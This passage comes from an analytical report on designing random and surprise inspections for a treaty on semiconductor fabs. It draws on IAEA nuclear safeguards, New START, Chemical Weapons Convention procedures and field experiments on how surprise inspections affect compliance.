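Here p is the share of cylinders that are false, n is the number checked on each visit, m is the number on site and k is the number of visits. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p and the total number of checks, n × k. The hold time matters because it determines m, and n cannot exceed m. Boyer and colleagues found that the two formulas led to similar inspection plans.

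### Production that never enters the books

An operator can also feed undeclared uranium into the plant, in which case the mailbox contains no entry to check. Inspectors then have to arrive while the undeclared cylinders are connected. Boyer and colleagues imagined an operator who conceals a fifth of the plant's capacity and needs 19 days to produce 75 kilograms of uranium-235. It avoids the annual stocktaking, when inspectors are sure to be present for 14 days, which leaves 351 days for cheating. The chance that at least one visit falls during the secret run is

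P = 1 − (1 − T / T₀)^r

where T is the length of the run (19 days), T₀ is the period in which it could happen (351 days) and r is the number of random visits. Twelve visits give 49 per cent and 13 give 51 per cent, so the IAEA would need 13 to reach its goal.

By the same formula, raising the chance of detection from a modest 50 per cent to 90 per cent would take 42 visits, and 95 per cent would take 54, or about one a week. An operator who cheats quickly is also less likely to be caught. One who concealed two-fifths of the capacity would finish in ten days, and inspectors making 13 visits would catch it only 31 per cent of the time.

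### Two hours' notice

The centrifuge halls contain commercial and military secrets, so operators do not want inspectors to walk in at will. Between 1980 and 1983 the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and six countries with an interest in centrifuges negotiated a compromise. Inspectors may ask to enter the halls without warning, either during a scheduled inspection or on a random date, and the operator must let them in within two hours.

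The rule is mainly meant to detect highly enriched uranium, and an operator would struggle to rearrange a hall's pipework in two hours. But two hours is plenty of time to disconnect an undeclared cylinder and wheel it away. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras at the points where cylinders are connected. The IAEA could switch them on when it announced an inspection, or leave them running and compare the cylinders in the pictures with the operator's declarations for every day of the year.

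For a fab, only the second option is good enough. Cameras that start recording at the announcement would miss anything a forewarned operator did an hour earlier, and an operator can hide a carrier of wafers much faster than a cylinder of uranium.

### The same calculation for finished wafers

Suppose a fab finishes and ships 500 wafers a day, and a treaty requires it to hold each for 14 days. The store then contains 7,000 wafers in 280 full carriers. Inspectors have a 14 in 365 chance of visiting on any given day, under a secret schedule that others can audit later. They draw 300 wafers from the store on each visit. The operator finishes 100 forbidden wafers on a single day and puts them in the store.

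If inspectors come while those wafers are there, they have a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The chance that they come at all during the 14 days is

1 − (1 − 14/365)^14 ≈ 0.42

The overall chance of detection is therefore about 42 per cent, and drawing more wafers would barely improve it. A longer hold time would:

| Hold time | Full carriers in store | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
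| 1 day | 20 | 4% |
| 7 days | 140 | 24% |
| 14 days | 280 | 42% |
| 30 days | 600 | 64% |

These figures are for a laboratory that can handle about 4,200 wafers a year. If it can handle only 300, or about 21 per visit, the chance of catching the single batch with a 14-day hold drops to 13 per cent. The chance of catching an operator who made 1 per cent of its year's output in violation would still be 93 per cent.

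Holding wafers ties up a fab's money for longer but does not reduce its production. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a 14-day hold costs about 0.4 per cent of the wafers' value (14/365 × 10 per cent). The delay may matter more to customers waiting for a scarce new processor. Enrichment plants have faced similar pressure, and Boyer and colleagues report that the IAEA sometimes made extra visits at an operator's request so that the plant could ship on schedule. A fab's customers would want extra visits too, but an operator can prepare for a visit it has requested.

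The fab in this example makes as many wafers in two days as Westinghouse declared assemblies in six months, so disks and tag checks would hardly be practical. But wafers spend months in production, which serves as a hold time with no extra delay. If each wafer takes 90 days, inspectors have a 97 per cent chance of coming while a given batch is on the line. They would have to draw their 300 from 45,000 wafers, which lowers the overall chance of detection to 82 per cent. If they could recognise a forbidden design only during the last 45 days and drew only from wafers at that stage, the overall chance would be 73 per cent. Both figures are well above the 42 per cent for the store, but the operator would have to let inspectors into the production area and sacrifice unfinished wafers.

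### Surprise inspections today

These methods are now part of the IAEA's ordinary work. According to IAEA (2022), the agency's glossary of safeguards terms, a routine inspection normally requires at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. The IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections without notice. Its approach for fuel factories includes short-notice random inspections, with mailbox declarations in nearly real time, and it can use them at other types of plant. The special access rule for centrifuge halls also remains.

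Japan accepted short-notice random inspections as routine at one fuel factory in January 1998, and the IAEA soon asked to extend them to the country's other fuel factories. Osabe and Okamura, in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, expected that these inspections could reduce the number of other inspections during the year. For enrichment plants, Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6*, describe a newer IAEA approach that uses random visits and a mailbox, and report a successful trial at Gronau in Germany. They warn that, after the draw, samples for the laboratory stay at the plant in a sealed cabinet for up to a year, and a broken seal could cast doubt on the whole batch. Wafer inspectors would do better to take their samples with them to avoid this risk.

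The IAEA commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection, depending on how thorough a check it wants. These targets are lower than the 95 per cent in the standard example. Its sample-size formula gives almost the same answer as Baker's, 296 wafers instead of 298.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, but its summary does not separate surprise visits from announced ones. Surprise depends on the host government's consent. According to the Director General's November statement to the board (IAEA, 2025), inspectors returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran after the military attacks on Iran in June 2025, but with advance notice.

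### How a journey gives away a visit

In the Westinghouse trial, the IAEA tried hard to keep its visits secret. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a 1995 account of the trial, reports that most of the inspectors travelled straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. This journey was much shorter than the one from Vienna, but the inspectors still had to cross the American border.

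A host government that wanted to help its factory could easily spot such a journey. The IAEA must get a state's agreement to each inspector before the inspector can work there, so the government already has the names. It can look for them on passenger lists and get several hours' warning. If inspectors need a new visa for every trip, the warning could be days or weeks. Westinghouse used its own employees, who were already at the factory, as escorts, but a government that insists on sending officials with the inspectors will learn of the visit before they enter the factory.

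If word of half the visits in the wafer example leaks early enough for the operator to empty the store of forbidden wafers, the chance of catching the batch held for 14 days falls from 42 to 24 per cent. The later audit of the schedule would not expose the leak.

A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring multiple-entry visas and stationing escorts permanently at the fab. Inspectors could also make decoy trips. If they flew in four times for every real inspection, an operator that cleared its store whenever it saw them arrive would have to do so four times as often, and would be more likely to be caught on camera or noticed by employees. Inspectors who lived near the fab would not need to fly in, so the operator might not learn of the visit until they reached the gate.

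## Selection on site under existing treaties

Once inspectors reach a site, they still have to choose what to examine. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, the inspecting side could choose freely. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate chooses many of the industrial plants it inspects by weighted lottery.

### Choosing one missile

New START was in force from 2011 to 2026 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In a "Type One" inspection, a team visited a missile, submarine or bomber base to check the host's figures, including the number of warheads on one missile. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the American Senate, give the order of events:

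1. The inspecting side announced a visit at least 32 hours before its team landed at one of two agreed airports. It did not yet name the base. The inspectors came from a list of up to 300 people that the host had already seen.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing.
3. Within one more hour, the host froze movement there. It could not take away missiles, or any closed vehicle, container or covered object large enough to hold one. It could not open closed silos or start work on warheads, except in an emergency.
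4. The host told the team how many missiles or bombers were present. If fewer than 50 per cent of the base's land-based missiles, 30 per cent of its submarine missiles or 70 per cent of its bombers were there, the team could switch to another base served by the same airport. It could also go home without using up an inspection.
5. The host had 24 hours from the naming of the base to bring the team there.
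6. At the base, the escorts gave a briefing of at most an hour and handed over written figures, including the number of warheads on each missile.
7. Only then did the team leader choose one missile, again in writing. The leader could also choose one launcher that the host had declared empty. At a bomber base, the choice was up to three aircraft.
8. The freeze ended for everything else but continued for the chosen items until inspectors reached them. The host then prepared the missile, and the inspectors counted its warheads, which could be under covers.

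With the minimum warning and the longest permitted delays, 61 hours passed between the announcement and the choice of a missile. The host knew which base the team had chosen for up to 25 of those hours, but after the first hour it could not legally rearrange anything. It also had to hand over its figures before it knew which of them the team would check, as nuclear factories do when they declare items in a mailbox.

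The figures had to cover each missile separately. Under the earlier START I treaty, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this rule put the United States' total at more than 5,900 deployed warheads in 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. Opening one missile would have done little to test such a total. Inspecting one wafer would likewise do little to test a fab's declaration if it gave only the number of wafers of each design.

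An hour's delay is too long for wafers, so a wafer treaty would need the freeze to begin as soon as inspectors name the fab, preferably when they are already at its gate. It would also need a different size rule, since a wafer fits in a bag 30 centimetres wide and cut dies fit in a pocket. New START exempted containers on the roads between separate parts of a base until they arrived at an inspection site. A similar exemption for the passages between a fab's buildings would let the operator leave forbidden lots there.

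### What free choice gained and lost

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of a second type at places that held only non-deployed weapons. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both sides used all 18 in 2011. buzb.uz's *New START expires* gives a total of more than 300 inspections, which is plausible because nine full years at 36 a year for the two sides combined would make 324.

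The inspections stopped by mutual agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and nothing has replaced it. That November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that the three countries will admit one another's inspectors in the near future. It instead proposes relying on satellites, which can count missile silos but cannot show which chips are on a wafer.

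One missile per visit is a small sample. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, ten random choices would include at least one of them 65 per cent of the time. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10 per cent. This was tolerable because a few extra warheads made little difference against a limit of 1,550. *The New START Agreement*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the purpose of these inspections as deterrence.

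The team leader did not have to choose at random or prove that the choice was random. This kept the procedure simple, and there was no random seed that someone could leak or rig. An inspecting government could also act on a satellite picture of odd activity at one silo without revealing that it had the picture. Each government inspected on its own behalf, so it could trust the choice because its own team had made it.

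An extra warhead would have been a violation no matter how the team had chosen the missile. The selection method matters more when inspectors find nothing. Ten compliant missiles are some evidence about all the others if they were chosen at random, but not if they were chosen for convenience. If wafer inspectors always took carriers from the racks nearest the door, an operator who noticed could keep its forbidden lots at the back. Finding 300 clean wafers would then be very little evidence about the rest, and parties who were not present would have no way of knowing this.

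Free choice can also become predictable. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, as saying in 2012 that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later. Russian bases could therefore expect visitors soon after a Russian team set off for America. The quota also made inspections easier to predict, because no more than two bases could receive a second Type One inspection in the same year. Once two had, no other base already visited could receive another until the next year.

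### A weighted lottery for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects for it. Several thousand ordinary factories make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists of dangerous substances but have equipment that a government might misuse. The OPCW can visit only a small share of them. The Convention's Verification Annex tells it to select these plants at random, for example with specially designed software, using three weighting factors:

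- an equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
- what the OPCW knows about each plant and its activities;
- proposals by member states, on a basis that the members had still to agree.

The annex gives no numbers for these weights, and member states have argued about all three. Some governments wanted to use proposals to send inspectors to plants that worried them, while others feared that rivals would use proposals to harass their industries. Without an agreement, the OPCW left proposals out and drew plants using the other two factors. In 2008 it began to favour plants with features more relevant to weapons production, and some members questioned its right to change the formula on its own.

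An equitable distribution could mean equal treatment of countries or of plants. The Convention limits the number of these inspections a country can receive each year, together with those of plants in one related category, to three plus 5 per cent of its declared plants in both categories, with a ceiling of 20. A country with ten plants can receive up to three inspections, one with 100 up to eight, and one with 1,000 up to 20. At these limits, inspectors would visit 30 per cent of the plants in the first country but 2 per cent in the last, so a plant that was cheating would be less likely to be inspected in the last country.

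Weights raise the same problem inside a fab. Suppose the treaty gives 1,000 of the 10,000 listed wafers five times the usual chance of selection because the operator has declared them as large processors. An operator with 100 forbidden wafers would declare them as something other than large processors. The 300 draws would then include at least one forbidden wafer about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent in an unweighted draw. This loss may be acceptable if the weights reflect things that the operator cannot easily misdeclare, such as which machines a wafer has been through. The parties would have to fix the weights, like the list, before the seed exists.

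The OPCW's lottery is random but not publicly verifiable, because the annex does not require it to publish a seed that members could use to repeat the selection. The plant's government also gets at least 120 hours' notice. Wafers may be gone after five days, whereas a chemical reactor will still be there, even if it has been cleaned.

### Securing a site after an accusation

The Convention also lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of any suspect place in another member's territory. The host state receives the request at least 12 hours before inspectors reach its point of entry. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording all vehicles that leave the site, for example with logs, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they begin monitoring the exits and may inspect departing vehicles, subject to limits that protect the host's secrets. The two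 sides may meanwhile dispute the perimeter's location, and the host can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

This procedure secures the exits without stopping activity inside, which suits a search for bulky equipment or traces of chemicals but would suit wafers badly. The annex exempts people and their private cars from inspection on the way out, and a full wafer carrier would fit in a car. The operator could also destroy wafers inside the building during the more than four days between the inspectors' arrival and their entry. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so only practice exercises have tested these rules.

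### Choosing among identical copies

Random selection can also help inspectors who distrust the host's equipment. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, considered how to measure a secret nuclear component without revealing its design. The instrument must stay under the host's control and may show only a red or green light. The inspectors then have little reason to believe the light, and the host cannot let them examine the instrument after it has recorded secret data. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described a way round this:

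1. The host presents several supposedly identical copies of the instrument.
2. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement.
3. They choose another at random and take it to their own laboratory.
4. If the two copies are identical, and stay so, checking the second is as good as checking the first.

A fab operator might insist on the same arrangement if inspectors wanted to screen wafers on site, because a microscope that could recognise a forbidden design could also record a legitimate customer's design.

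If the inspectors take home only one copy to check, a host that rigs half of a large number of copies still has a one in four chance that they measure with a rigged copy and take home a sound one. If they take home ten copies, the host's best chance of cheating undetected falls to about 3.5 per cent, which it gets by rigging one copy in 11.

New START used a similar method for radiation detectors. When the host supplied them, inspectors could partly dismantle several sets in advance, seal them and leave them in a secure airport room that the two sides could enter only together. Each visiting team then chose from the stored sets. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could examine the detectors again and delay naming the base by up to 12 hours.

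MacArthur and colleagues warned that people often treat random selection as a "panacea". Inspectors still have to check the instrument, but random selection lets them do so later, in a building they control, with enough time to take it apart. But they then need continuity of knowledge, which is assurance that neither copy has changed since the selection. The copy that remains in the host's building is the hardest to keep watch over. Smaller parts are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship, but also easier to lose track of.

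### From the draw to the laboratory

A wafer draw makes the same exchange. Inspectors do not have to strip a chip in the fab, but they must get the right wafer to the laboratory unchanged. A wafer is less than a millimetre thick, and the operator probably has hundreds of permitted ones that look much the same. Existing treaty procedures suggest the following steps:

1. Inspectors and staff read the wafer's serial number together and compare it with the committed list. They also make a detailed image of the surface, because an operator could copy a serial number onto another wafer much more easily than a pattern of tiny random defects.
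2. Inspectors keep the wafer in sight until they seal it. New START gave them a right to "uninterrupted visual contact" with the vehicle that carried a missile's front section. If the host took an object out of sight to prepare it, inspectors could first check that the room held nothing similar, then watch or seal every exit. The same rule would work for a machine that unloads wafers behind a closed door.
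3. Each side puts its own seal on the case, so that neither can open it unnoticed. New START teams could bring 100 unique seals and three rolls of tape that showed tampering.
4. Representatives of both sides travel with the case and attend its opening. The laboratory compares the wafer with the image made in the fab.

A seal can show that nobody has opened a case since it was sealed, but not that the right wafer went in. The image and continuous observation are therefore as important as the seal.

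Duplicate samples protect both sides from a dishonest or careless laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep part of every sample, and at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. Wafer inspectors could have the dies cut apart in front of both sides and divide them at random into three sealed portions, one for the inspectorate, one for the operator and one for a third state to hold in reserve. Because the division is random, neither side can choose which portion incriminating dies go into.

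If a wafer held large dies, each portion would contain about twenty, which is enough for simple checks but not for stripping a separate die to each layer. The laboratory could take more copies from neighbouring wafers in the lot, but only after confirming that they carry the same design. Otherwise an operator could put one forbidden wafer among 24 permitted ones, and the laboratory could reconstruct the design from permitted chips instead of forbidden ones.

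The treaty would also have to settle who is responsible for a broken seal. If damage cancelled the test, a guilty operator would damage the case to avoid it. Damage in the operator's custody should therefore count as a missing wafer. If the damage happens in the inspectorate's custody, the laboratory can test the reserve portion. The safest arrangement never leaves the wafer in the operator's sole custody.

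### Free choice, dice and computed lists

| | Free choice | Dice or tokens for each wafer | List computed from a public seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the operator might foresee it | Habits or a leak | Rigged dice or marked tokens | Early access to the seed |
| Proof for absent states | None | Witnesses and video | Anyone can repeat the calculation |
| Room for secret suspicions | Yes | No | No |
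| Work needed for 300 wafers | Little | Hours | Seconds |

Drawing tokens from a bag is easy to understand, and both sides can count the tokens before and after. It is a reasonable way to choose one missile or one lot. To choose 300 wafers, inspectors might draw 300 of 400 lot tokens and then, for each lot drawn, one of 25 position tokens. These 600 draws would take two and a half hours at 15 seconds each, and the operator would learn the selection one wafer at a time. It is quicker to roll dice once for a seed and have a computer apply the published rule to the committed list.

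A computed list reveals every selected wafer at once, so it depends on the freeze more than free choice does. The freeze has to stay in place until the inspectors have collected the last wafer. New START kept its freeze on chosen items for the same reason.

### Following suspicion

A purely random draw ignores anything else that inspectors know. This matters most for small violations. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 wafers are forbidden, and an informant claims that all ten are in a particular group of 500. The inspectors can still test 300:

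| How inspectors use 300 tests | Chance of detection if the tip is right | If the tip is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All at random from the whole list | 26% | 26% |
| 150 from the suspect group, 150 from the rest | 97% | 15% |
| All from the suspect group | Over 99% | 0% |

Splitting the tests is better than ignoring the tip if the tip has at least a one in seven chance of being right. Using every test to follow the tip would be reckless, because the operator may have planted it to direct the tests to an innocent group. An operator that could do this would not need to predict the draw.

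Only the random share of tests supports a general statement about the fab, so inspectors must record beforehand which tests belong to it. Random selection also implies no accusation, so a government can accept a random visit as routine. A challenge inspection, by contrast, begins with a public accusation, which may be one reason no state has requested one.

Directed tests can expose an informant even when they succeed. Anyone can recompute the public draw and see which wafers the inspectors picked by hand, and the operator may work out from these who informed on it. The inspectors can make this harder by also picking some wafers that they have no reason to suspect. New START teams never had this problem, because nobody could tell whether their choices came from a tip, a hunch or no particular reason.

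## Experiments on surprise inspections

Treaty practice and the 1993 trial at Westinghouse show that inspectors can make surprise visits, but nobody measured whether those visits changed what the hosts did. Researchers have measured how surprise inspections affect behaviour among fish sellers, drunk drivers, polluters and hospitals. Some of these studies were randomised trials, which used a lottery to assign predictable or surprise inspections. Others were natural experiments, in which an existing rule separated the two groups almost as well as a lottery would.

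### Learning where inspectors do not look

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a trial they ran with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Fish sellers in Chile travel in groups, called circuits, between street markets that open on different days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the 106 circuits in the trial. They kept to a regular timetable for 39 of these. For the other 44, the researchers varied the days at random without changing the number of visits per week. Sellers caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

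To learn what happened when no inspector was around, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the month. The trial also compared circuits that inspectors visited once a week with circuits they visited twice a week.

| Type of inspection | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
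| Predictable days | −6 | −22 to +10 |
| Unpredictable days | −19 | −38 to −1 |
| Twice a week | −7 | −26 to +12 |
| Once a week | −16 | −34 to +1 |

Unpredictable inspections reduced sales by 13 points more than predictable ones. If predictability made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The evidence that unpredictable inspections reduce sales at all is a little weaker. In a second version of the calculation, they reduced sales by 16 points, with an interval that includes zero, although the gap between the two schedules is still 13 points.

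Sellers found several ways around the inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed it was from August, before the ban, which inspectors tended to let pass. Sellers also offered more hake in markets the inspectors did not visit. After a fourth inspection, nearly every seller who still had hake was hiding it or passing it off as frozen. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule.

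Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this behaviour with a simple model. Let b be the seller's profit from a day's hake, p the chance of an inspection that day, F the fine, h the chance that a hiding place works and c the cost of using it. The seller can expect to make

selling openly: b − pF

selling from a hiding place: b − pF(1 − h) − c

Suppose the daily profit is $30, the fine is $200 and the daily chance of an inspection is 25 per cent. The expected fine is then $50 a day, so selling openly loses $20 a day on average and the seller stops. But if a hiding place works 70 per cent of the time and costs $5 a day in lost sales, the expected fine falls to $15 and selling from it makes $10 a day. Inspections frequent enough to end open sales may therefore fail to end hidden ones, once sellers have learned from enough visits where inspectors look.

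This could be why weekly inspections seemed to work better than twice-weekly ones. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the model predicts that frequent visits work better in the long run, once sellers have nothing left to learn. This evidence is too weak to justify cutting the number of wafer inspections. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by a research network that supports such trials, reports that the fisheries service later made its enforcement less predictable.

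### Moving to another road

Drunk drivers can avoid a police checkpoint by taking a different road. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) compares checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan that stayed at the best location with checkpoints that rotated among three. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* gives the sample as 183 police stations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect. These figures cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry, which has the same title as the paper (Banerjee, 2017).

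Rotation made the checkpoints harder to predict, but it also put police on three roads instead of one, so some of the benefit may have come from covering more roads. The researchers find clear evidence that drivers learned about the crackdown and adjusted. They calculate that police should do half of their checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with, because offenders will otherwise move there.

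### Clean air on measured days

For decades, the United States ran something close to an experiment in predictable inspection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether a county's air is clean enough. Many of them run only one day in six, and running a monitor every day costs about twice as much. The EPA used to publish a calendar of the sampling days a year ahead, so anyone could see when the monitors would be off.

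Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution near 1,193 of these sites on both monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. After months when pollution exceeded the legal limit for the annual average, the gap was more than 7 per cent. When pollution was far below the limit, there was no gap.

Weather and traffic are unlikely explanations, since neither follows a six-day cycle. Zou also looked at 490 sites where the monitor had closed. After the closures, pollution on what would have been sampling days rose to match other days, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back when the monitors were on.

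The gap tended to be large in counties with many wood product manufacturers, whose plants usually have spare capacity and can shift work from one day to another. Coal-fired power stations can't do this as easily, because they often run around the clock and adjusting their output for a single day would be expensive.

Local governments seem to have helped their areas pass. They face penalties if their air fails the test, and they can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy when pollution is high. Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The effect is small, but it is the best evidence in these studies that a government will help its own area pass an inspection.

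More recent data show a different pattern from Zou's. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 2014 to 2020. When monitors were off, pollution was about 9 per cent higher around sites that sampled one day in three and about 4 per cent higher around sites that were supposed to sample daily. The result for one day in six was inconclusive. Zou had found a clear gap at one day in six and no significant gap at one day in three.

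Zou's estimates deserve more weight than the Inspector General's calculation, which did not allow for the weather or remove days with wildfire smoke. Whether the monitor was on explained only about half a per cent of the variation in pollution at the one-in-three sites. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

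If the gap at daily sites is real, a similar one could arise in a fab. The state and local agencies that run the monitors can switch them off for maintenance, and they could choose days when they expect bad air, though the Inspector General found no proof that any agency had done so. A fab operator who decides when the cameras need maintenance would have the same opportunity.

The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and now gives it to state and local agencies on a "need to know" basis. This keeps it from factories as long as nobody passes it on. But if local governments have been timing their warnings to the monitoring schedule, some of the people who were using the calendar still have it.

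### A few minutes' warning

An inspection trip can also lose its surprise once it has begun. In Las Vegas, health inspectors often check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip, so the first inspection alerts the other restaurants. Makofske used shared buildings in Los Angeles County as a natural experiment on anticipation in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (2018), and did the same with the Las Vegas visits in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (2021).

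A warning affects some violations much more than others, because kitchen staff who hear that an inspector is next door can throw out spoiled food but cannot replace a broken refrigerator. The order of visits is also not truly random, because an inspector may start with the kitchen that looks worst. If inspectors secured a fab's buildings one by one, staff in the last building would likewise have plenty of time to act, so the freeze on wafer movements must begin in every building at once.

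In a Finnish study of food factories, *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, unannounced inspections were 2.4 times as likely as announced ones to end in a poor grade. Some of this difference may be because inspectors chose to give notice to factories they already trusted.

An inspection method that catches more offenders does not necessarily deter more of them. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), on ticket inspectors in public transport, cites earlier findings that plain-clothes inspectors catch more passengers without a valid ticket. Passengers can spot and avoid uniformed inspectors, but seeing a uniform also reminds them that they might be caught. A wafer inspection can be hard to avoid and still provide that reminder if its rule is public and its date is secret.

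### Hospitals with little reason to prepare

One large trial found no clear advantage to surprise inspections. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, compared announced and unannounced inspections at 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and was led to expect an inspection on the two days before it. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

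The inspectors made 16,202 checks against 113 indicators of good practice. Hospitals met the standard in 96.5 per cent of checks when they expected the visit and in 96.0 per cent when they did not. After allowing for differences between hospitals, the estimated effect of surprise was a fall of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 1.3.

The trial therefore rules out the 5-point difference that the researchers designed it to detect, but not a smaller difference that would still matter. Hospitals with announced inspections failed only 3.5 per cent of checks, so an increase of 2.5 points would raise the failure rate by about 70 per cent.

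The hospitals also had little to gain from preparing, because the results were not public and could not affect their accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may have decided not to prepare, though the researchers could not confirm this. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

Evidence from real accreditation suggests hospitals do prepare when the result counts. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, a study of a single hospital, performance rose sharply before an inspection and dropped immediately afterwards. An Australian pilot, the only earlier empirical comparison Ehlers and colleagues knew of, indicated that more organisations would fail with only short notice. Australia has since made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals. The protocol *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice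 Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (2026) describes a planned study of how this affects the hospitals' safety culture.

### Why the results differ

Three conditions could explain most of the pattern: whether people can hide a violation quickly, whether they gain by hiding it, and whether they can learn how the inspectors work.

| | Time needed to hide a violation | Gain from hiding it | Opportunity to learn | Result |
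|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish sellers in Chile | Seconds, with a cooler | Avoiding a fine of two weeks' earnings | Repeated visits in one month | Unpredictable visits cut sales by 13 points more |
| Drivers in India | Minutes, by another road | Avoiding a penalty | Two months of checkpoints | Only rotating checkpoints had a clear effect |
| Polluters in the United States | About a day, with spare capacity | Large near the legal limit | No need, because the calendar was public | 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days, over 7% near the limit |
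| Hospitals in Denmark | Minutes for a form, months for staff habits | Almost none | A single visit | No clear difference |

This explanation fits the results, but the studies weren't designed to test it. Fish stalls and hospitals differ in many other ways, and four settings are too few to separate the causes. Zou's study supports it best because it compares places under the same calendar. The gap was larger in places that were close to a penalty and in places where local industry could adjust its output.

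### What a fab could hide in time

A fab operator making forbidden chips would have a strong reason to hide them and many visits from which to learn. How quickly it could hide them depends on the method:

- **Changing the records.** Relabelling a lot in the fab's software takes seconds. An operator who knew the date of a visit could keep false labels off the system until the day before. If the operator must commit to its list every hour, late relabelling leaves a trace.
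- **Moving the wafers.** This takes minutes, and staff can bring the lot back when the inspectors have gone. It is the nearest equivalent to putting hake in a cooler, and surprise makes the most difference here.
- **Destroying the wafers.** Breaking them also takes minutes, but the operator loses the chips and has to explain the missing wafers.
- **Turning them into permitted wafers.** This is practically impossible. A fab cannot remove weeks of patterned layers and put a different design in their place. It would have to start again with new silicon.

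An hour's warning of an inspection helps an operator far more if it can move forbidden wafers than if it can only destroy them. Under the visiting schedule in the nuclear section, inspectors have a 97 per cent chance of coming at some point during a wafer's 90 days of production. If the operator always got an hour's warning and could hide forbidden wafers only by destroying them, it would lose 97 per cent of them. Inspections would almost stop forbidden production, even though they never surprised the operator or found a forbidden wafer. If the operator could instead move the wafers to a hidden room and bring them back, the same warning would protect them all. Preventing this with good cameras and guarded exits can therefore matter as much as keeping the inspection date secret.

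It is easier to stop an operator from learning the inspection dates than from learning the inspectors' habits. Even if a daily lottery decides the dates, the operator can still notice which rooms the inspectors enter first, which cupboards they never open and how long they take to count the carriers. Chilean sellers learned similar habits within a month, and a government with several fabs could collect observations from all of them. Inspectors should also choose their route and some of their search locations at random.

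A country with more than one suitable fab could also move its forbidden production, as the fish sellers and drivers did. Suppose it has two such fabs, each holding finished wafers for 14 days, and inspectors can make 14 visits a year. If they make all the visits to one fab, they have a 42 per cent chance of catching a single batch there (calculated as for finished wafers in the nuclear section) and no chance at the other. If they choose between the fabs at random for each visit, the chance is about 24 per cent at each.

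In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an inspectorate with too few visits does more good in the long run by concentrating them on one market, because spreading them thinly may deter nobody. A government that would accept a 24 per cent risk but not a 42 per cent risk would cheat under the random plan. Under the concentrated plan, it would use the other fab unless that fab lacked the machines or materials for the job. If production can move freely, the only real remedy is to pay for more visits.

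### From fish sellers to governments

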